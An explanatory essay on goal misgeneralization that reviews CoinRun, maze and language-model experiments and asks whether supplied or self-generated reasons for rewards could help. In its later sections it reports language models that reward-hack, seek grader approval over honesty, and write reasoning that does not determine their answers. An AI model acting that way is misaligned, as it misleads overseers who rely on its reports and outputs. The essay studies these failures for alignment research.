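# Could training models to explain why behaviour was rewarded reduce goal misgeneralization?

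## What is goal misgeneralization, and why do correct rewards not prevent it?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model stays capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training rewards were correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a program that controls the game's character, starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. After training, researchers move the coin to a random spot. The agent still gets past the enemies and obstacles, but it runs to the end of the level and often skips the coin.

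Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) designed this test and published the first experimental demonstrations of the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into its next action, and here it is a neural network. In CoinRun, the network receives only the pixels of the screen. Touching the coin yields a reward of 10 and everything else yields 0. The agent never receives a sentence such as "coins are worth ten points". The algorithm strengthens whatever the network did before the reward of 10 arrived, which in these levels always included approaching both the coin and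 the end wall.

The intended goal is to reach the coin, which is what the designers rewarded. Running to the right is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. Training is confounded when the two goals always go together, because the agent earns the same rewards whichever one it pursues. Moving the coin creates a deconfounded test, in which the two goals require different behaviour. Such a test is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations the agent met in training.

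### The other test environments

Langosco and colleagues built three more tests from the same family of games. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one route.

In the first maze game, a mouse is trained to reach a piece of cheese that is always in the top right corner. When the cheese is placed elsewhere, the mouse still goes to the corner. In a second maze game, the mouse is trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random locations, so it can't learn to go to a fixed position. When it then has to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it goes for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers meant "yellow things" or "lines", and the training rewards were consistent with both.

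In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels have twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory.

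The CoinRun agent learned two different proxies from the same rewards. Its policy learned "move right", while its critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates how much reward is still to come, learned "get to the wall". The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest estimate to the spot just before the wall.

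*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still uses these environments, and calls the levels where the two goals require different behaviour "distinguishing levels". A low score alone does not show goal misgeneralization, so the paper also measures whether the agent does well on the proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, for instance, it counts the keys the mouse is carrying. No distinguishing level has more than three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has collected more than it can use.

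### Definitions, and two failures that look similar

Langosco and colleagues write *R* for the intended objective and *R′* for the objective the agent appears to optimize. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize an *R′* different from *R*. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. One explanation treats the policy as an agent with some goal *R*; the other treats it as a device *d*, a fixed rule with no goal. Each is an average over the possibilities, weighted by a prior η:

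$$A(\tau)=\sum_R \eta(R)\,P(\tau\mid R), \qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d \eta(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the probability of the path $\tau$ under the agent explanation, and $D(\tau)$ is its probability under the device explanation. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and $A(\tau) > D(\tau)$ on average. The researchers computed both in a small grid world and reported them as negative log-probabilities, where lower is better. For a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, the agent explanation fitted far better (14.1, against 30 for the device explanation). For a policy that had memorized one route and got lost from a new starting point, the device explanation fitted slightly better (69, against 72 for the agent explanation). The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge by looking at behaviour.

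*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a broader definition that does not require reinforcement learning. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with the goal* of performing a task if, without any tuning, it can be viewed as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to have any desire to pursue it.

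One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten dialogues in which the computer gets the unknown values from the user and then evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every expression in the prompt had exactly two unknowns. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. The ten dialogues were equally consistent with the rules "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question before answering".

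Another of their examples shows how goal misgeneralization differs from capability failure. An agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training it can follow an expert bot that knows the order. If the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. If they instead replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully and collects repeated penalties, even though it observes its past reward. It would have scored better by doing nothing, which is one reason researchers worry more about goal misgeneralization than about capability failure.

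Reward hacking is another distinct problem, in which a flaw in the reward lets the model earn it in a way the designers did not want. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is incorrect in reward hacking and correct but underspecified in goal misgeneralization. A reward hacker scores highly on the reward function, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it once the situation changes. Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have met few harmful questions in training and learned to "be informative", which would be goal misgeneralization. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*,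 a post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports that reward hacking can also arise when the labels are correct.

### Many goals fit the same rewards

Training searches through the possible settings of a network's parameters for one that scores well on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well there but behave differently elsewhere. The score can't be used to choose between them. As Shah and colleagues explain, which one training finds then depends on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. The argument establishes that the rewards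 permit the wrong goal, but not how often training produces it.

Forming questions in English is an example. A learner could turn a statement into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For simple sentences, both rules give the same result. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) analyses 79 small language models trained only on sentences where the rules give the same result. All 79 reached perfect accuracy on such sentences, but they differed from one another on sentences where the rules give different results.

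Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often. For example, the agent encounters keys before chests, and more often than opened chests. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers a geometric guess at why training favours simple goals, which is that they constrain fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement them and training is more likely to find one. The post includes no experiments.

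How easy a feature is to learn varies, however. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations. Shape generally guided the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. When an agent trained on one object and then on another, its attraction to features of the first persisted, even if those features played no part in the second stage. To predict which proxy an agent will follow, a designer therefore needs to know the network and its full training history, as well as the rewards.

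### Turner's objection

The account so far suggests that training keeps the goals that earn the most reward, and that the preference for easy features breaks ties. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that this account makes the wrong prediction about one of the best-known examples of goal misgeneralization.

The example is a mouse network from the first maze game, trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. Going to the corner did not maximize training reward, because the mouse could reach the corner and still miss the cheese. A filter with a tie-break should therefore have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) tested the trained mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4%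 of them. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, although it should not affect an agent that simply weighs reward against travel time.

The researchers found eleven channels (grids of numbers) about halfway through the network that track the position of the cheese. They overwrote these channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the surroundings determine which one guides its behaviour. An earlier write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, says that even "cheese plus corner" is too simple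 a description.

The objection is sound against a strict version of the filter, in which inductive biases only break ties between goals that fit the rewards equally well, though few researchers hold that view. Langosco and colleagues had already noticed, with some surprise, that their mice kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was not always there. Turner accepts the ambiguity argument when the cheese is always in exactly the same square. The objection still changes what a remedy has to do. If a network has several tendencies of varying strength, the remedy must strengthen the right one across many contexts, and testing in only a few can miss those where it failed.

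### Tests in language models

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are examples of the desired answers, and often use reinforcement learning to make answers that pass some grader more likely. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Recent tests build confounding into one of these stages and remove it afterwards.

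Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report the experiment most similar to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and applied reinforcement learning with the right answer always at option A. Every reward was correct. On new problems with the options shuffled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.82 to 0.31, and its share of A answers rose from 0.26 to 0.94. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not develop this bias towards A. The bias could also extend beyond mathematics. On one moral question, a small Qwen model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B.

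Some of these models also reasoned to the right number and then picked A anyway. Qwen2.5 3B did this in about 19% of answers according to a check that matched the final number in the reasoning, and in 66% according to a judge model that read the reasoning. The two estimates differ widely, but both show that a model can write correct reasoning that doesn't determine its choice.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent's intermediate choice between searching the web and running Python code. During reinforcement learning, factual questions carried an irrelevant tag and mathematics questions did not. The researchers then added the tag to mathematics problems. When it resembled a web-index reference, the agent searched on 40.1% of one set of problems, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so checking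 only the answers would have revealed very little. When the tag instead marked mathematics questions during training and hinted at code, no comparable habit formed. The agent had learned to search well but had made little progress on mathematics, which suggests that an agent needs to be competent at a skill to form a wrong association with it.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model deliberately built to fit the filter picture. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on demonstrations from two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The resulting model behaved like each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, and lowered accuracy on the same questions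 labelled B from 0.40 to zero. The researchers also prove that, in an idealized mixture of fixed policies, training drives the weight of every policy with less than maximal reward towards zero. Initial weight acts as a tie-break between equally rewarded policies, with the one that starts with more weight pulling further ahead. This result requires the component policies to stay fixed, which need not hold for the maze network.

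Goal misgeneralization can show up in tests without deliberate confounding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid-world agent that is drawn to keys even though they open nothing. The authors conjecture that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

The hardest proxy to rule out is the grader itself, because a model that learned to do whatever the grader rewards would earn full reward in any training run, whatever the designers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for this using synthetic document training, which teaches a model facts through generated texts that resemble its original training material. One copy of a model is taught that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that another party, such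 as the developer, prefers the opposite. A second copy is taught the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy will favour the style it was taught the grader prefers. This gap between the copies tended to grow across successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

### The proposal

In CoinRun the designers know why the agent got its 10 points, and the reward does not carry that knowledge. An obvious idea is to hand it over: to train the learner on the reason for a reward as well as on the reward. A supplied reason is an explanation from someone, or some program, that knows the intended goal, such as "the points came from touching the coin, and the wall had nothing to do with it". A self-generated reason is one the learner produces itself, without being told the answer. The proposal comes in three variants:

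- The learner predicts a supplied reason. While it trains on the task, it also has to output the explanation that goes with each reward, and the algorithm corrects it when the explanation is wrong.
- The learner studies supplied reasons beforehand. A language model, for instance, reads texts about what its designers want and why, and only then trains on examples or rewards.
- The learner generates its own reasons. After an action or an answer it states why it thinks the reward came, and it trains on what it wrote.

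A supplied explanation can name the coin because whoever writes it knows the coin is the goal. A CoinRun agent that has to work out its own explanation sees only the confounded levels, where "I reached the end" explains every reward as well as "I got the coin" does.

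## What can a stated reason add that more rewards cannot?

In confounded training, rewards can't separate the intended goal from a proxy. But designers often have the full reward function, as program code or at least as a description in ordinary language, and they use it only to calculate rewards. In a December 2019 online forum post titled *what are some non purely sampling ways to do deep rl*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked what else they could do with it.

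The post lists several possibilities. Designers could build a copy of the reward function into the network so that it can look up the reward for any outcome it considers. They could use interpretability tools to find how the network represents the reward, then force that representation to match the real reward function. Or they could fine-tune a language model to turn descriptions of reward functions into the best actions under those rewards. The weakness of the built-in copy is that the network gets only the rewards it looks up, so its plans may still fit any other reward function that would have given the same results.

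A supplied reason hands over a small part of the reward function directly. A short calculation shows how much that can be worth.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and considers two hypotheses about CoinRun: the designers reward reaching the coin, or they reward reaching the end of the level. Because moving right is easier to learn, the learner starts with a probability of 0.2 for "coin" and 0.8 for "end of level", which is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of the new observation if "coin" is true, divided by its probability if "end of level" is true.

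In a confounded episode the agent reaches the coin and the end together and receives 10 points. Both hypotheses predict exactly that, so the factor is 1. After *n* such episodes the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 1^n=\frac{1}{4}$$

and the probability of "coin" is still 0.2, whether *n* is ten or ten million.

Now someone who knows the goal attaches a reason to one episode. The writer is careless, and names the true goal only nine times in ten and the other goal once in ten. The reason names the coin. Then

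$$P(\text{coin}\mid\text{one reason})=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx 0.69$$

A second reason that also names the coin, with errors independent of the first, gives

$$P(\text{coin}\mid\text{two reasons})=\frac{0.2\times 0.9^2}{0.2\times 0.9^2+0.8\times 0.1^2}=\frac{0.162}{0.170}\approx 0.95$$

Two carelessly written reasons gave the learner information about the goal that ten million rewards could not, because the content of a reason depends on the goal even in an episode where the reward does not. The learner starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the goal. One such reason removes 0.36 bits on average, while the reward from a confounded episode removes none.

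The calculation measures the available evidence, but a neural network may use that evidence poorly. The network would have to connect the word "coin" with the coin on the screen, and even if it could name the goal, it might still not pursue it.

### When the reasons share their mistakes

The jump from 0.69 to 0.95 depends on the two writers making errors independently. Suppose the second writer copies the first half the time and otherwise works independently. If "coin" is true, the second reason agrees with a correct first one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If "end of level" is true, the second reason agrees with a mistaken first one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The second reason then multiplies the odds of "coin" by only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, instead of 9, and the probability of "coin" rises to about 0.80. If the second writer always copies, it stays at 0.69.

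A designer who generates reasons in bulk is likely to run into this. Suppose one program writes every reason, and there is a 2% chance that its author misunderstood the goal, in which case every reason names the wrong goal. Even if the program makes no other mistakes, a million reasons naming the coin multiply the odds by only 0.98/0.02 = 49, so the probability of "coin" can't rise above 0.92.

A finding in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) suggests that training tolerates independent errors fairly well. The researchers had a language model judge 1,000 answers against a list of requirements, 16 times each. Only 24% of the answers got the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. Reinforcement learning with this inconsistent judge still produced a model that generalized well to unfamiliar tasks. Their explanation is that random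 errors cancel out over many updates, while a bias shared by all the judgements builds up. If the same is true of supplied reasons, unrelated mistakes in many of them would be less harmful than one mistake repeated throughout.

### Reasons that the learner writes itself

A self-generated reason is a harder case. Let *G* be the goal the designers have in mind, *D* the training episodes with their rewards, and *K* everything the model knew beforehand. The model produces its explanation *E* from *D* and *K*, plus some randomness in how it picks its words. Once *D* and *K* are fixed, *G* has no further influence on what the model writes:

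$$P(E\mid G,D,K)=P(E\mid D,K)$$

It follows from Bayes' rule that

$$P(G\mid D,K,E)=P(G\mid D,K)$$

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Suppose two design teams train identical models on the same confounded levels, but one team wants the model to get the coin and the other wants it to reach the end of the level. Both models write any given explanation with the same probability, because their training is the same, so a reader can't tell from an explanation which team wrote the rewards. In the worked example, the learner might write "coin" one time in five under either team, so the factor is 0.2/0.2 = 1.

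Training on such explanations can even do harm. Suppose the training procedure treats the learner's own text as if it came from the writer who is right nine times in ten. The learner writes "end of level" four times in five. When it does, its probability for "coin" falls from 0.2 to about 0.03, although its text contains no new information about why it was rewarded.

Li and colleagues state the general rule in terms of mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *X* be the true task and *Z* the trained model. If the model learns about the task only through the data, then

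$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)$$

This is the data processing inequality: no processing of the data can reveal more about the task than the data contain. With an outside signal *S*, such as a test suite, a fixed judge or a person, the limit rises to

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D)$$

A supplied reason is an outside signal in this sense. If we count the model's earlier knowledge as part of *D*, the added term is zero for a reason the model generates itself.

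They also repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier judgements, leaving it to infer what a good answer required. It accepted fewer answers in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, even though the answers stayed the same and each critique looked reasonable on its own.

Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) reach a similar view in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a review of how people and language models learn without new input. They argue that the gains come from reorganizing what the learner already has, and that the process is reliable only when something outside the model checks it. One method they discuss, STaR, has a model write out its reasoning and then fine-tunes it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Checking the answers provides an outside signal, which helps with arithmetic. In confounded training, the same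 check cannot help choose between the goals, because "head for the wall" leads to the rewarded result as often as "head for the coin".

None of this proves that self-explanation is worthless. It narrows down where a benefit could come from, and there are three candidates.

A language model that has read about thousands of video games has good grounds to think that coins are worth points, but it may still run to the right after training. Writing an explanation could lead it to act on that knowledge. The equations allow for this because they already condition on *K*. But *K* contains information about what designers usually want, so a team with an unusual goal would get a plausible but wrong explanation. For example, the team might have cared about crossing the level and added the coin as decoration.

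**Extra computation.** The data processing inequality does not account for limits on computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from only the rules of its games. In the classical theory, it gained almost no information, because the rules already determine the best moves. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and computation can increase this amount. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly distinguishes processing, which makes existing information more accessible, from observation and independent checks, which add information.

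Thinking therefore helps a learner identify the intended goal when the data contains evidence that the learner missed during training. If the coin was away from the wall in 10 levels out of 10,000, a learner that reviews its episodes and tries to explain them could find those exceptions. If there were no exceptions, no amount of thinking would let it work out which goal was intended.

**A stated reason could change which features the network represents.** In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that an ordinary CoinRun agent has no internal representation of the coin. They trained a second policy to decide, at each moment, whether the agent should act or hand over to an expert. When this policy received the screen image as input, it called the expert in 11.4% of the moments when a coin was present and never when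 there was none. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). In that case, it had learned to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often happened to be.

An agent that has to produce the word "coin" at the right moments needs some feature that tracks the coin. Having that feature does not make the coin the agent's goal, but later rewards or reasons could then connect the feature to its goal.

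All three can shift the odds between goals that fit the rewards equally well. The lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes a training method that might output any agent that performs optimally in training. A method that makes the learner explain itself may favour some of those agents over others, in which case the lemma no longer applies as it stands. The conditional independence rules out a shift that favours the intended goal because it is the intended one. If the shift does favour that goal, it is because the model's prior knowledge happened to suit these designers.

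### Removing the ambiguity from the data

The standard remedy is to change the levels. In the worked example, a single episode in which the agent touches the end wall, misses the coin and gets nothing reduces the probability of "end of level" to zero, because that hypothesis predicts 10 points. A clean counterexample like this is stronger evidence than any finite number of error-prone reasons.

Neural networks need more than one such example. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more often in the test, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. In mazes, however, the mouse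 kept using location as a guide until the corner region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests smaller differences in the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of its three environments, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goals before the agent learned the intended goal. In the third, it needed about 1%. The paper also proves that a small share can fail. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible score in a level is at most 1, an agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing in confounded levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. Training only gets within some distance ε of the optimum, so when α is no larger than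 ε, it can stop at the proxy-following agent.

These percentages suggest that a network may need thousands of counterexamples, whereas the Bayesian learner in the worked example needs only one. There are no grounds to expect a network to use stated reasons more efficiently, so training on them would probably take many too.

The paper's remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its score falls furthest below the best achievable score, a shortfall called regret. A second program, the adversary, stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps training it on those levels. The paper proves that, with a perfect adversary and near-perfect training, the agent's score stays within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels.

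All versions of the method worked with 1% distinguishing levels in the cheese-in-the-corner maze, where ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which calculated regret exactly and made random edits to stored levels, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried. But exact regret is rarely available outside toy environments. When the method had to estimate regret in Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training, because the agent almost never reached a high score in the distinguishing levels, so their estimated regret was low.

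A language model can also look for the ambiguity. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused the training of a maze mouse after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 a sample of its runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 pick the better run in each of about 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on these preferences. They then resumed training in the original mazes, with the reward model supplying the reward.

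They tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear in training. The mouse generalized better at seven of them and about equally well at the other three, including size 1, where the cheese was always in the same square. GPT-4's prompt specified that the goal was the cheese, so training did use knowledge of the designers' intent. But the mouse received it as a reward, in mazes where going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same thing. A sentence attached to the same run could have mentioned the cheese and not the corner.

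### Learners that notice rival goals and ask

Some methods have the learner keep several hypotheses open and ask a person to choose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for classifiers, using a network with several output heads. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. Training requires the heads to label these photographs correctly and to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled photographs that include cows in the desert. One head can then become an animal classifier and another a background classifier. A person labels the few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that got them right. In tests where a misleading feature matched the label in every training example, 4 of these extra labels were enough to beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128.

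Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. After normal training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards. A proprietary algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end of the level. The table gives the share of test levels in which each agent got the coin.

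| Agent | Levels with coin reached |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reward a person picked | 71.70% |

The person contributed one bit by choosing between two pictures, each typical of a high score under one of the candidates. That is about the smallest reason a person could supply. It was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two, which it could do only because it had seen levels where the coin and the wall were apart. Getting the coin in 71.70% of levels is also some way from solving the problem, since an agent that ignores the coin gets it more than half the time.

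Asking for help is less useful if the agent doesn't recognize when it needs help. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent request help whenever it was unsure of its next action. Even rare requests improved its results. But it mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level hadn't ended, and it rarely asked when it passed the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did clearly better. The first agent probably asked too late because it had no representation of the coin and so couldn't notice that the coin was misplaced.

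### What the designers need to know

To build a counterexample by hand, designers have to know which proxy they are trying to break, and often they don't. Li and colleagues trained a judge to tell correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic from incorrect ones. By accident, all the correct examples came from a family of models that wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from a family that wrote tersely. The judge learned to detect length and style, though its written reasoning still appeared to examine correctness and its training reward kept rising. The researchers noticed only because its accuracy on a balanced set of examples had stopped improving. Once they knew what the proxy was, they mixed the sources and the problem went away.

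Ruling out one proxy can also leave another in place. In the second maze game, random placement ruled out location as a proxy, but the mouse still followed colour instead of shape.

Writing a reason takes less foresight than writing a counterexample, because designers need to know only the goal, which they normally do. It still takes some foresight, because the wording matters. "You were rewarded for reaching the yellow line" is true, but it doesn't help the mouse choose between a yellow gem and a red line. "You were rewarded for reaching a line, and its colour doesn't matter" makes the right choice clear, but a designer who thinks to add the part about colour has already partly noticed the proxy.

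Regret-based training doesn't require anyone to name the proxy either, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the agent can train in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal once the adversary finds them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both assumptions hold in a simulated maze. They are much harder to satisfy for an assistant that gives medical advice, because nobody can stage and reliably score the rare case in which the answer that pleases the patient differs from the one that helps.

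When the proxy is pleasing the grader, rewards can't provide a counterexample, because the grader sets them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a training method with no preference among capable agents may produce a model that gives whatever answer the grader would mark as correct, instead of an honest one. This holds even if the grader makes no mistakes in training, as long as it would make mistakes elsewhere. In a written reason, developers can tell the model that the marks are meant to encourage true answers and that the grader is sometimes wrong. But if training also rewards the model for how well it repeats that reason, the same ambiguity returns, because the model can learn to write whatever explanation earns the mark.

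## Does explaining help people find the rule behind correct answers?

People also learn wrong rules from correct feedback. Asked to compare 2.86 and 2.357, many fourth and fifth graders say 2.357 is larger because it has more digits after the decimal point. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, suggests that they carry this habit over from whole numbers, where more digits always means a larger number. A child who has compared only whole numbers gets every answer right by counting digits, so the teacher has no reason to suspect a wrong rule until the child compares decimals, where the number with more digits can be smaller.

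Psychologists have been testing since the 1980s whether people learn better when they explain answers to themselves. In most of these experiments, learners see the correct answers but not the reasons for them. Their own explanations add no evidence about the rule the teacher has in mind, so any benefit must come from better use of the information they already have.

### The self-explanation effect

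Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) watched students work through example exercises in a physics text. The best learners explained the material to themselves without prompting and justified each step (recounted in Matthews and Rittle-Johnson, 2009). Psychologists call the gain from this habit the self-explanation effect. The observation doesn't establish that explaining causes learning, because able students may explain more. In a 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues therefore asked some eighth graders to explain each sentence of a text about the circulatory system and others to read the text twice. The explainers learned more. Later experiments found benefits in areas including arithmetic, geometry, argumentation and balance-beam problems.

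Chi's theory is that explaining leads learners to fill in steps that the text leaves out, and to repair their own understanding when they notice that it conflicts with what they are reading. *Student Self-Explanations*, Mr Barton Maths' survey of this research for teachers, reports that Chi even argues that a wrong explanation can be useful, because the learner is likely to run into a contradiction later. The survey expresses slight doubt about that. Confounded training gives a specific reason for doubt, because the learner never meets the contradiction. For example, a child who explains "this number is larger because it is longer" can compare whole numbers for years without meeting a counterexample.

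### Explaining someone else's correct answer

The closest human parallel to the proposal is an experiment on number conservation that Robert Siegler published in 1995. In this classic task, an adult sets out two rows of objects and then changes one of them, for instance by spreading the objects out, and the child says whether one row now has more. Children who haven't mastered the task typically choose the longer row. Length is a proxy for number that works most of the time in daily life.

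Siegler gave four training sessions to five-year-olds who had failed a pretest, divided into three groups. The first group answered each problem and then heard whether the answer was right. The second did the same and also explained their own answers. The third heard the correct answer and then had to say how the experimenter had known it.

The children who explained the experimenter's reasoning got 62% of the problems right over the four sessions, while those who explained their own reasoning got 48%. These second-hand figures come from Isegoria's blog post *Being asked to explain the experimenter’s reasoning produced considerably more learning* (2021), which says that explaining the experimenter's reasoning also produced considerably more learning than feedback alone. Mr Barton Maths quotes a later chapter in which Siegler writes that the children who received only feedback did not improve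 at all over the four sessions. Among the children who explained the experimenter's reasoning, those who improved most at explaining it also improved most at answering correctly.

All three groups received feedback that contradicted the length rule, but the children who had to explain the correct answers made the most use of it. Siegler's explanation is that people who are told an answer is wrong often accept this without asking why it is wrong or how they could get the next one right, and that asking them to explain makes them look for a reason.

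The experiment doesn't test what happens without such evidence. If the longer row had always had more objects, "you looked at which one was longer" would have explained every correct answer.

The weaker result from explaining one's own answer also matters for designing training. *Self-explanation, feedback and the development of analogical reasoning skills* describes a similar result with 110 children aged six and seven, who completed picture matrices over seven sessions in one of five conditions. Explaining their own answers was not the most effective condition, probably because children then spend effort justifying their wrong answers. Siegler accordingly limits the conclusion to cases where the other person's answers are consistently correct. For a CoinRun agent, explaining why the designers awarded 10 points would be equivalent to the successful condition, while explaining why it moved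 right would be closer to the less effective one.

Siegler's wider theory resembles Turner's view of the maze mouse, in which a network has several tendencies of different strengths. Siegler holds that children use several strategies at the same time, and that good ones gradually displace poor ones. Even after children master a faster and more accurate way to add, for example, they still use their older methods on some problems. In his view, a child can drop a poor strategy for good only by understanding which features of a problem make the strategy unsuitable. Consistent with this, Siegler found that children learned more when they explained both why correct answers were right and why incorrect answers were wrong than when they explained only the correct ones.

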